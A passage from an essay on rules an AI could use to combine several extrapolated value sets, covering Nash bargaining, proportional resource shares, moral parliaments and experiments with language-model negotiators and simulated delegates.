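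Caspar Oesterheld suggested maximizing the sum of the parties' scores after normalizing them by variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than if it had never cooperated. In his example, two agents both score 0 if each pursues its own aims. If the first does the second a favour instead, they score −1 and 3. The other two possible outcomes are (−3, −1) and (−4, 2). Both agents' scores have the same variance, so normalizing doesn't change their relative size, and the rule selects the favour because its total of 2 is the highest. The first agent loses 1 and gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to take part.

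The Nash solution can't produce this result if the disagreement point is what each agent gets by pursuing its own aims. Treutlein also argues that it is a natural focal point, an answer that people who can't communicate might each expect the others to choose. It follows from a few plausible axioms, and models of actual haggling lead to it too. When two parties take turns making offers and delay carries a small risk of breakdown, the agreed division approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks. The solution is also stable, in that if we fix what some parties get under it and let the rest renegotiate, they reach the same result. Treutlein's searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though he allows that Nash's fame and the fact that his solution came first may partly explain this.

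The argument against normalization applies to extrapolation only if endpoints represent parties who could withdraw. E1 can't withdraw from a computation inside an AI, but the people whose values it represents might refuse to let the AI be built, and they would have good reason to refuse if the rule selected their worst future. The focal-point argument applies less well, because a single AI combining its own runs has no distant strangers to coordinate with and so gains little from a rule that is easy to guess.

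### Bargaining simulated by language models

The AI could also have language models represent the endpoints and negotiate, instead of calculating a solution from known scores. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI should do what the affected people would agree to under ideal conditions, and they use the Nash product as one way to define the ideal. Because computing such agreements takes a lot of computation, they want the AI to rely on simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones.

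They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models told to follow rules wrote little but often got the hard cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both easy and hard cases but wrote the most. Models told to choose between the methods wrote a moderate amount and were still highly accurate. However, the researchers had determined the correct answers to the hard cases by asking what such a negotiation would produce, so the experiment tests whether models can carry out the method, not whether the method gives the right answers.

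Experiments in which models negotiate over payoffs have had more mixed results:

- *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o could earn as much as humans, but did so with concessions meant to win acceptance, whereas humans tended to insist on fairness. Simple statistical agents earned more than either.
- According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), models trained on records of human negotiations copy the humans' poor agreements, which leave gains that both sides could have had.
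- *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models realized more of the possible gains and were more reliable at avoiding contracts worse than no deal.
- *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) had a model practise against a frozen copy of itself with conflicting aims. This improved its handling of conflicts without reducing its general abilities.

A model's tendency to concede is a particular worry when it represents an endpoint. If the model representing E1 concedes more readily than the one representing E2, the result will depend on that difference as well as on the weights and scores.

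Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a model play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One chose a plan to put to a vote, and if the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, twice under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group with less than its fallback payoff. When all three representatives had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited every group.

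Unanimity has the same effect as Nash's requirement that no party fall below the disagreement point. It prevented harm but didn't produce the available gains. In 60 further games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four plans would have benefited everyone, and in every game the representative who stood to lose asked for one of them. The proposer put such a plan to the vote only 6 times. When Ali also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, this rose to 31, about what picking a plan at random would have achieved. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may make better proposals.

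In one game, the fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42. The representative at risk asked for a plan that scored 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one that scored 77, 33 and 71, and the vote failed. The Nash solution is the requested plan, because it has the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. Its gains of 10, 16 and 18 multiply to 2,880, compared with 640 for the only other plan that benefited everyone. An AI that already knows its endpoints' scores has little reason to make simulated representatives bargain.

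Models can also approach the Nash solution without negotiating and without anyone choosing it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own outputs, using only those that users have picked. If two groups of users like very different outputs, the model ends up producing each group's preferred kind in proportion to that group's share of users. This split is the weighted Nash solution for two extreme options.

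Discussion helps more when it uncovers new options. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They expect to divide it or fight over it, until they reflect on what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have nearly everything they care about. London and Mohseni prove that clarifying one's values before bargaining improves the Nash solution for all parties in expectation. The proof assumes that the parties think they might discover differences between versions of an option, and that they don't expect reflection to raise or lower their opinion of the option as a whole.

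This is a reason to extrapolate values before bargaining, and to let the endpoints' values shape the list of options. Suppose closer study revealed a version of B with a larger human region and happier minds elsewhere, worth 6 to E1, 6 to E2 and 8 to E3. With the worst outcomes as the fallback and lotteries allowed, the Nash solution would give this version a 99% chance and D a 1% chance. The gamble between A and C would disappear because E1 and E2 would no longer need it.

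## Dividing resources in proportion to weight

The rules discussed so far make one choice for all the endpoints. If the endpoints disagree about how to use money, land or galaxies, the AI could instead give each one a share proportional to its weight, to be used according to that endpoint's values, and allow trade between endpoints.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a view on which global health charities are by far the best use of money, and 40% in a view that favours future generations. Splitting the money 60/40 between them seems natural, but the usual rules don't lead to that split. Following the most credible view means giving everything to health, and so does choosing the option most likely to be best.

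Adding up scores gives the same result. Suppose that, on each view, a dollar for its own cause is five times as good as a dollar for the other. If *h*% of the money goes to health, the score is 100 + 4*h* on the health view and 500 − 4*h* on the future view. The weighted total is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when health gets all the money.

The Nash solution can recommend 60/40 if both views are risk-neutral, just as it divided James's budget between poverty and animal welfare. But suppose the fallback is the random dictator lottery and the health view scores getting *h*% of the money at √(*h*/100). Getting 36% for certain then scores the same as a 60% chance of getting all of it, because √0.36 = 0.6. This weakens the health view's bargaining position, so the Nash solution gives it only half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a view should get a smaller share because it is cautious about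 risk.

### What each endpoint owns

Lloyd's property-rights theory treats each view as the owner of a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that view. Owners can use their shares in any way open to the decision-maker, or make contracts with one another. The decision-maker should then carry out the owners' combined actions. In the donor's case, no contract would benefit both views, so the money stays divided 60/40.

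In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) proposes a similar approach called internal bargaining, in which the owners divide the person's time as well as money. Plant relies on everyday intuitions about bargaining and leaves the exact rule open. Lloyd and Plant later developed Moral Marketplace Theory with Patrick Kaczmarek.

In the two formal accounts, owners make a deal only if none of them would do better if everyone spent separately. The accounts differ in how they choose among such deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash solution, so credences matter only through the shares. Lloyd wants a rule that also works for views without numbers based on lotteries. The rule considers only deals that leave no owner worse off and that no other deal improves on for everyone. A deal's score for an owner is the fraction of these deals that the owner likes no better than it, and the rule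 selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. If three owners rank the deals X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z from best to worst, the rule selects Y, the only deal nobody ranks last.

### A trade between nearby and distant worlds

Forethought suggests that some groups might value resources in our solar system more than those in distant galaxies, while others don't care about location. To see how such groups could trade, suppose there are 100 units of nearby resources and 100 of distant ones, and each endpoint assigns value only to the units it owns. One endpoint has a weight of 0.6 and values each nearby unit at 10 and each distant unit at 1. The other has a weight of 0.4 and values every unit at 1.

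| | First endpoint owns | Value to it | Second endpoint owns | Value to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 60 nearby, 60 distant | 660 | 40 nearby, 40 distant | 80 |
| After trade | 93 nearby | 930 | 7 nearby, 100 distant | 107 |

Both endpoints gain from trading at any rate between 1 and 10 distant units per nearby unit. The table shows the Nash solution, in which the first endpoint trades all 60 of its distant units for 33 nearby ones. Lloyd's rule selects the same trade if we measure the range of possible deals in units of resources. Neither method requires comparing the 930 with the 107.

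Owners can also trade over time. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equal owners each receive 50 units now and 50 later. The first mainly wants something available only now, and the second something available only later. If they spend separately, each scores the result at 750. If the first decides how to use all 100 units now and the second decides how to use all 100 later, each scores the result at 1,100.

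Credences may change before the second half of such a deal is carried out. Lloyd proposes working out what the owners would have agreed to if the decision-maker had always held the present credences and evidence. A view that loses support would then also lose most of its claims. An AI could do the same after further runs, as long as nobody had yet used the resources.

Owners may also oppose further runs. Plant worries that an owner who expects more study to reduce its share will oppose the study. Lloyd replies that each owner is certain its own view is true, so it expects an infallible oracle to vindicate it and would even give up resources to consult one. That reply is less convincing for extrapolation, because an AI might be able to forecast that more runs will favour some other endpoint.

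### Choices that cannot be split

Suppose you have 10% credence that you should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% that you shouldn't. You can't divide this decision in proportion to your credences, so Lloyd gives each owner a lottery ticket with a chance of making the decision equal to its share. Owners can trade tickets or agree beforehand what the winner will do. If a resource comes in several indivisible units, each unit gets its own lottery, so the result approaches a proportional division as the units become smaller and more numerous.

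Tickets can lead to a definite choice when a compromise is available. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and canaries in another. Two equally credible views score saving the giraffes at 10 and 10, saving the canaries at 20 and 5, and leaving both shafts alone, which saves some of each, at 16 and 8. A coin toss between the views' favourites has expected values of only 15 and 7.5, so the ticket owners agree to leave the shafts alone.

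The trolley case has no such compromise, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing the man. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer the alternative of doing whatever the lottery is most likely to select, which here means not pushing him.

Neither version helps much with the four-endpoint example if the AI must choose one future. The tickets reproduce the random dictator lottery, and no group of endpoints can make a deal that all its members prefer to it. Choosing the most likely result instead selects A, the human future, as plurality does.

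Plant prefers to link decisions over time. Suppose you have 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible. The second view could overrule the first, but it would then lose the first view's cooperation on later decisions. It does better by giving up meat, which matters little to it, in return for something like more charity work. This works well for a lifetime of small decisions, but an endpoint that gives way on the whole future may never get a later decision in return.

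### Extreme stakes and heavy demands

Proportional shares limit what an endpoint can gain by assigning enormous stakes to an option. If you have almost no credence in a religion in which a donation can save a soul from damnation, you allocate almost none of your money according to that religion. In the four-endpoint example, E4 would get 1% of the resources however highly it scored D, the long shot.

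Plant argues that we can resist such claims without rejecting long odds in general. It may be reasonable to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, since everyone agrees that those lives would have value. It seems less reasonable to do something that will certainly succeed but has only a one-in-a-million chance of being worth anything.

Dividing resources into shares also limits how much a demanding view can require. Suppose someone has 10% credence that they must give most of their wealth to the poor, and otherwise thinks such giving is optional. If they add up the views' scores, they may have to give nearly everything. Under Plant's approach, they would give about 10%, or perhaps a little more. Kaczmarek and colleagues would permit them to give either that share or everything, because both are acceptable on the view that giving is optional.

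The disadvantage is that the division also ignores real differences in stakes. If some credence moves from a view to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much, the shares stay the same. Lloyd replies that such comparisons between views are probably meaningless, but this reply is less convincing for endpoints that share a value.

### When one owner's choices harm another

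In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane gives equal credence to a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is gravely wrong. If each view spends its half of her money separately, one funds fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects cancel out. Suppose each view scores spending all the money on its own cause at 10, on the other's cause at −10, and on malaria nets at 3. Spending separately is worth only 0 to each view, so they agree to put all the money into nets.

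Such agreements depend on the sizes of the shares. Plant notes that an owner with £1,000 may prefer to keep funding its favourite cause, even if an owner with £1 slightly undoes that work.

The approach also doesn't automatically protect an owner from what others do with their shares. Lloyd compares this to gossip. If I know something embarrassing about you, I may repeat it unless you pay me to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Similarly, an endpoint strongly opposed to suffering would have to give another endpoint resources in return for not creating miserable minds, even if that used up much of its share.

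This could encourage threats. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them because Bob cares about them. An AI that only simulates the bargaining can prevent this. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that, without a deal, each view's share goes to what that view actually recommends, so pretending to want something worse can't improve its terms. But people who actually owned galaxies could make real threats. If bad outcomes weigh much more than good ones, carrying out threats with even a small fraction of resources could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. Bans are also risky, because a majority could ban things that a minority values highly.

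### Resources that work only in large amounts

Spending 40% of a career on research may achieve much less than 40% of what a full research career would. Plant suggests that two views could agree on a career that one of them favours and direct most of the donations to the other's cause. Lloyd considers someone who can't do useful climate research part-time. The view that favours this research would have to obtain all her working hours, and it may not have enough resources to trade for them. In that case, both views would favour her taking a well-paid job and dividing the income between them.

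D has the same difficulty, because it needs nearly all resources and E4 owns 1%. E4 could stake its share on a 1% chance of owning everything, and endpoints that value resources in proportion to their amount would accept the bet at slightly better than fair odds. But the bet would bring back the gamble that division was supposed to avoid.

### Whether the shares need a justification

A more basic objection is that these accounts assume what a theory of moral uncertainty should explain, which is how credence ought to affect a decision. They use credence to determine ownership from the start. The weighted Nash solution instead treats credence as bargaining power, which doesn't always produce proportional shares.

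Lloyd replies that the shares follow from the theory's underlying idea that a market should begin with a fair distribution and then let people trade. This gives bargaining a less arbitrary starting point than a fallback chosen for its results. But the approach still assumes that a view's fair share equals the credence in it.

Lloyd also considers whether the attraction of a 60/40 split is just a bias. Investors often put four fifths of their savings into bonds when their provider offers four bond funds and one share fund, and four fifths into shares when it offers four share funds and one bond fund. That looks irrational, but Lloyd finds that the intuition for splitting resources between moral views survives reflection much better.

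Whether division makes sense also depends on what the endpoints represent. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, considered modelling the worldviews behind its grants either as agents that trade or as beliefs with probabilities. It acknowledges that an investor who knew which stock would do best wouldn't diversify.

Even without that knowledge, division has a drawback if endpoints are evidence. If exactly one of the donor's views is right, giving everything to health sends an expected 60% of the money to the right cause, while splitting it by weight sends 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. But splitting guarantees that at least 40% goes to the right cause. That guarantee seems more valuable if the endpoints are parties, because it means neither ends up with nothing.

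*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) argues against separate budgets on the grounds that they can imply inconsistent relative values. In the trade above, one endpoint would give up ten distant units for one nearby unit, while the other would give up only one. Trade removes some of the waste this inconsistency causes, so the objection is strongest against division without trade.

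### Dividing a civilization's resources

A civilization that could reach other galaxies would have far more to divide than a donor. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI might also make it easier to find and enforce such deals.

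This works because the majority needs only a small part of the universe. The gains are smaller if both groups want as much as possible of one thing and don't care when or where they get it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that even if two such groups found a use of resources that was almost perfect for both, trade would only double what each could get alone. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two groups that care about worship but follow different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares about the environment.

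In the four-endpoint example, suppose each endpoint valued a divided universe in proportion to how much of it resembled each future. Dividing the universe by weight would then score about 4.7 for E1, 4.2 for E2 and 6.0 for E3, the same as in the random dictator lottery but without the risk that one endpoint takes everything. E1 and E2 would both prefer this to B, the shared future, which they score at 3. But E1 may not value a division this way. In its favourite future the rest of the universe stays empty, and it gives B a low score even though humans keep a region of their own, so what the others did with their 60% could spoil the result for E1.

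Separate ownership can also leave everyone worse off when people share some values. In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values filling it with simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as filling it with happy civilizations, and cares almost nothing for other people's simulations, so they all simulate themselves. If they all created happy civilizations instead, each would consider the outcome a thousand times better, because there would be a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much.

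But each person would do better still by letting the others pay, and Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to prevent this through voluntary contracts, even with advanced technology. Forethought tentatively favours spreading ownership widely while letting a government tax people for shared goods that they vote for. The civilization would still need a rule for combining values to decide what to tax and which shared goods to buy.

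## Setting up a moral parliament

The moral parliament is one proposal for making decisions that can't be divided. Imaginary delegates represent each moral theory, or each endpoint. They bargain and vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result.

According to Newberry and Ord, Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) called it an under-determined metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. In his example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Newberry and Ord's 2021 report was the first formal account.

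### Seats, motions and negotiation

Each theory gets seats in proportion to a person's credence in it. In the simplest case, it gets one delegate per percentage point. In the four-endpoint example, there is one delegate for each run. If credences include fractions of a percent, Newberry and Ord suggest enlarging the parliament until every theory has a whole number of delegates.

Somebody must then decide what the delegates vote on. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom conceded that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense. They imagine the parliament appearing in mid-session for each decision, with the main options already listed, and most theories of moral uncertainty also assume such a list. (Whether the parliament should sit for each decision or settle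 a whole life at once is a separate problem.) For extrapolated endpoints, the designer or the AI would have to choose the options, which gives them a good deal of power over the outcome.

Before voting, delegates may trade votes on different motions, put forward new options, or agree to support a compromise. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail but had no full definition of it. Some participants in the forum discussion proposed replacing these negotiations with the Nash solution, which would make the result calculable but turn the parliament into the kind of bargaining already described.

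### Voting by lottery

For the final vote, Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. If nobody makes a deal, this is the random dictator lottery. They avoid that name because delegates negotiate first, so the winning option may be a compromise.

Suppose two groups have 51 and 49 delegates. Each scores its own favourite at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 8. Under plurality voting, the larger group can take its favourite and ignore the other 49. Under proportional chances voting, the groups can expect only 5.1 and 4.9 without a deal, so both do better with the compromise. Even a small minority can bargain, because each vote it moves away from an outcome that others may dread lowers that outcome's chance of winning by one percentage point.

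The drawback is that the lottery will sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, but it also says that voting by chance has significant problems.

Bostrom's sketch already contained a remedy, which Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, but the decision-maker then adopts the option with the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't know.

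In the example with 51 and 49 delegates, the trick works by misleading the majority into accepting 8 when it could have had 10. If there is no compromise, it misleads the minority instead, which expects 4.9 and gets 0. A participant in the forum discussion points out that a small enough minority facing a yes-or-no question would never win, although its delegates would think they had a chance. They might give up votes on other motions to raise an option's chance from 20% to 30%, which gains them nothing if a rival option has the other 70%.

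The secret could also be hard to keep if the delegates are language models. The trick has been public since 2009, so descriptions of it may well be in their training data.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four views. Three are utilitarian: one counts only the welfare of humans, another counts the welfare of vertebrates, and the third counts the welfare of all animals, including clams. The fourth is a deontological view that forbids eating pork.

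| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. If she chooses the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because three delegations strongly oppose the pie and one strongly opposes the clams, but none strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord expect that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would also lead to the curry.

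Their verdict is an informal judgment about how the talks would go, and it seems doubtful for a single dinner. Curry is the worst of the three options for Human Welfare, so its delegates have no reason to accept a deal for curry. The Animal Welfare delegates would vote for curry anyway, so they have nothing more to offer Vertebrate Welfare in exchange for giving up the clams.

A deal on clams looks easier. Suppose Human Welfare scores the pie at 10, the clams at 9 and the curry at 0, and the No Pork delegates would split equally between clams and curry without a deal. Human Welfare's expected score from the lottery is then 7.6. If every delegation except Animal Welfare votes for clams, that score rises to 8.1, and Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork gain as well. Clams then win with 90 votes. The curry becomes more likely if the parliament has decisions to make beyond this dinner and Animal Welfare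 can give way on one of them in exchange.

### Compromises that a weighted sum would miss

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose one theory scores option X at 10, which is excellent, and option Y at 1, which is barely tolerable, while a second theory reverses these scores. A third option, Z, scores 5 on both. Many people would choose Z, but a weighted sum never ranks it first, whatever the weights and scales. X and Y average 5.5 on each theory, so at least one of them always has a higher total than Z. Even if Z scored 6 on both theories, it would win only if the first theory had between 44% and 56% of the total influence, counting both weight and scale.

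The argument shows that some possible parliaments differ from every weighted sum, but it less clearly supports the parliament Newberry and Ord recommend. If the two theories have equal numbers of delegates, a lottery between X and Y is worth 5.5 to each, so delegates on both sides who go by expected scores will refuse a Z worth 5. With unequal numbers, at least one side will still refuse.

Their parliament does have an advantage when the compromise is better. Suppose Z scores 7 on both theories, and the first theory has 70 delegates and the second has 30. Adding up the scores, weighted by each theory's share of delegates, selects X by 7.3 to 7. In the parliament, all 30 of the second theory's delegates and 37 of the first's could agree to vote for Z. The delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, and under that lottery the agreement raises the first theory's expected score from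 7.3 to about 8.0 and the second's from 3.7 to about 5.0. Z gets 67 votes, so the decision-maker adopts it.

### The four futures in parliament

In the four-endpoint example, E1's and E2's delegates will refuse B, the shared future, because the lottery is worth more to them. They will refuse it even though B seems the natural compromise, since it beats every rival in a pairwise majority vote. The table compares the expected scores of several outcomes. The last row shows the improved version of B from the discussion of bargaining, with E4's delegate voting for D, the long shot.

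| Outcome | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery without deals | 4.73 | 4.23 | 5.95 |
| B for certain | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| A for certain | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Improved B with 99 votes, D with one | 5.95 | 5.95 | 7.92 |

No deal over the original four futures would benefit everyone who joined it, as with the lottery tickets in the property-rights approach, so each delegation votes for its favourite. Under Bostrom's trick, the AI adopts A, the human future, because it has the most votes. E2's delegates expected 4.23 but get 0. If they and E3's delegates had known the real rule, their 59 votes could have elected C, the happy future, which is worth 10 to one delegation and 9 to the other.

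The improved version of B, however, can win with 99 votes, because all three large delegations prefer it to the lottery. The outcome here depends mainly on whether somebody thinks of that option and is allowed to propose it.

The deal also has to be binding. If E1's delegates promised to support the improved B and then voted for A, their expected score would rise from 5.95 to 7.55. The other delegations have similar incentives, and if all of them broke their promises, they would be back at the original lottery.

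In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) designed a voting rule for this problem called Maximal Partial Consensus. Voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option at 5 approves of it if fewer than 5% of voters don't. Once approvals are settled, the rule draws one ballot at random. Of the options that voter approves, it selects the one with the most approval overall. If E1, E2 and E3 all rate the improved B at 5, only E4's single delegate withholds approval, so B has a 99% chance of winning. If E1 backs out, the 5% condition also fails for E2 and E3, and everyone's votes return to their own favourites. E1 then gets 4.73, so it has no reason to back out.

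Heitzig and Simmons compared this rule with others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. Average satisfaction, measured from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, was about 61% under this rule, 67% under plurality and 57% when a ballot was drawn at random. The rule also left about 40% less to chance than a random ballot did. They think such rules best suit everyday decisions, in which luck evens out, and remark that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household. Chance is even less suitable for choosing between whole futures.

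### Parliaments that people have built

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, discusses steering AI agents with a simulated parliament, such as one whose delegates are 40% utilitarians, 30% Kantians and 30% virtue ethicists. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity, which the Kantians would adamantly oppose. Hendrycks expects a parliament to make catastrophe less likely without guaranteeing a good result. The outcome would depend heavily on the voting rule, since a true lottery could give the utilitarians a 40% chance of getting their way.

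Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors fill a parliament with worldviews, whose delegates don't talk to each other, and choose a rule for dividing money between 19 hypothetical projects. The tool scores each project by who it benefits, what kind of good it does and how risky it is, and each worldview has its own weights for these features.

Rethink Priorities tried the tool on a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two thirds of whom were utilitarians. With the same delegates and nine projects, following the favourite theory funded work against global catastrophes, maximizing expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and Nash bargaining spread the money widely. The results also depended on factual assumptions. Multiplying the assumed scale of one project by ten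 made it a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Rethink Priorities cautions that deontological views may not fit the tool, because they often concern what is permissible rather than how much value something has. A later version applies the tool to funding for movement building.

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes building each delegate from three AI models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores the results from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on people's stated calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about those needs. In training, a modifier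 would earn a bonus for a winning edit only if it also fitted the modifier's own theory well enough, which is meant to discourage delegates from simply pleasing the others.

Although the proposal describes delegates who believe a lottery will decide the vote, the final step picks the answer with the highest credence-weighted score. This makes it closer to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, with the modifiers adding new options. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. Three chatbots saw 40 scored examples and then rated 20 new answers under three theories, and their errors were on average 57% smaller than those of chatbots that gave one score for all three. The comparison favored the chatbots that gave separate scores, because a single number can't match three different targets, and it is weak evidence about whether the delegates would reach good compromises.

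In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had two panels of six delegates, all personas played by OpenAI's o3 model, debate how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four fixed policies. The second panel replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser. Both panels voted 4–2 for ranking patients by prognosis and breaking ties with a weighted lottery, but with different coalitions. Three of the four delegates who sat on both panels changed their votes (the paper's abstract says four). On the first panel, the consequentialist wanted to reassign ventilators from patients who were doing badly, estimating that this would save six to nine more lives. On the second, it decided that lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust outweighed the gain.

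Zohny attributes the changes to the new members' arguments. That is plausible, but each panel met only once and the model's answers vary at random, so rerunning the debate with the same members might also have produced some changes. If a delegate's estimates depend this much on who the other members are, an AI should run the debate many times before acting on the result.

A delegate may also fail to hold its assigned view. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six language-model agents drafted constitutions and voted on the provisions. The Hegemon, the persona most likely to dissent, voted against 94% of provisions when a model from Z.ai played it. It voted against none when a model from Mistral played it, because that version went along with everyone else. Equal votes also didn't produce equal influence. The agent playing an expert on digital rights supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers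 could trace to one agent, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. If E1's delegate were as agreeable as Mistral's Hegemon, its 40 seats would give E1 little influence.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. When groups of language models had to engage with different perspectives, they came to agree on which considerations mattered but not on what to prefer. The paper questions whether models reason as the people they represent would. This already matters in practice because *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI representatives, set up from people's stated views, deliberate for them. *KITA AI* (2026) presents a more cautious design that reports lasting disagreement between its agents as a finding. Such a finding may help a human committee, but an AI that has to act would still need a rule for what to do next.

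### Whether it requires a theory of ideal government

Newberry and Ord raise a general objection to their own approach. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and political theorists don't agree on which is best. Fully specifying a moral parliament may therefore be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. They consider this a challenge to overcome rather than a refutation.

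An imaginary parliament avoids some of the difficulty, because its members have no careers to protect and its designer can require them to be honest. But the designer must still decide when a majority may override a minority and how much strong feelings should count, the same questions that made combining endpoints difficult.

Newberry and Ord also describe the parliament as a family of rules that can include its rivals. Each choice of procedure gives a familiar method:

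- If the largest party has absolute power, the parliament follows the favourite theory. In the four-endpoint example, it selects A.
- If delegates approve every option they find acceptable, without deals or tactics, it selects the option most likely to be permissible. This is A if each endpoint approves only its favourite, and C if E3 also approves C.
- If delegates score the options and the highest total wins, it maximizes expected choiceworthiness. Requiring every delegate to give its worst option 0 and its best 1 is range normalization, which selects C.

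A parliament could also elect the Condorcet winner, B, so telling an AI to use a moral parliament does not by itself settle which future it should choose. The comparison is still useful for showing what some rules would look like as constitutions. Few people would defend giving absolute power to a party with 40% of the seats, at least if the delegates represent people with claims of their own.

The designer also cannot easily leave the choice of constitution to the delegates. E1's delegates would want to give the largest party absolute power, E2's would want delegates to score the options, and E3's would want to select the Condorcet winner, because each rule selects the future that their endpoint ranks first. They could not settle this by voting without first agreeing on how to count the votes.

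## Strategic voting and vote trading between delegates

Under almost any constitution, delegates will sometimes do better by misstating their preferences on a ballot, which is called strategic voting. They may also trade votes, promising support on one question in return for support on another.

Strategic voting and vote trading aren't problems if an AI reads each endpoint's preferences directly and fills in the ballots itself. A common argument for Condorcet methods is that they give voters few chances to gain by lying, but MacAskill and colleagues give it no weight because moral theories can't lie. Newberry and Ord imagine delegates who bargain, but suggest that the designer could avoid strategic voting by stipulating what the delegates know, just as Bostrom's trick stipulates that the delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote.

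Both answers work for delegates who exist only in a thought experiment. But if a language model plays E1's delegate and is told to get the best result it can by E1's values, it chooses its own ballot, and an honest ballot may not serve E1 best. The designer can withhold the other delegates' instructions but can't rule out that the model will guess them, especially if copies of one model play every delegate. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* doubted that the inventiveness of intelligent delegates would bring a parliament closer to the right answer, and proposed a fixed algorithm for deciding which deals each delegate accepts. That would make the delegates predictable, but less likely to think of a compromise nobody had listed.

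### Rules that reward honesty

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if at least three options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, it is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

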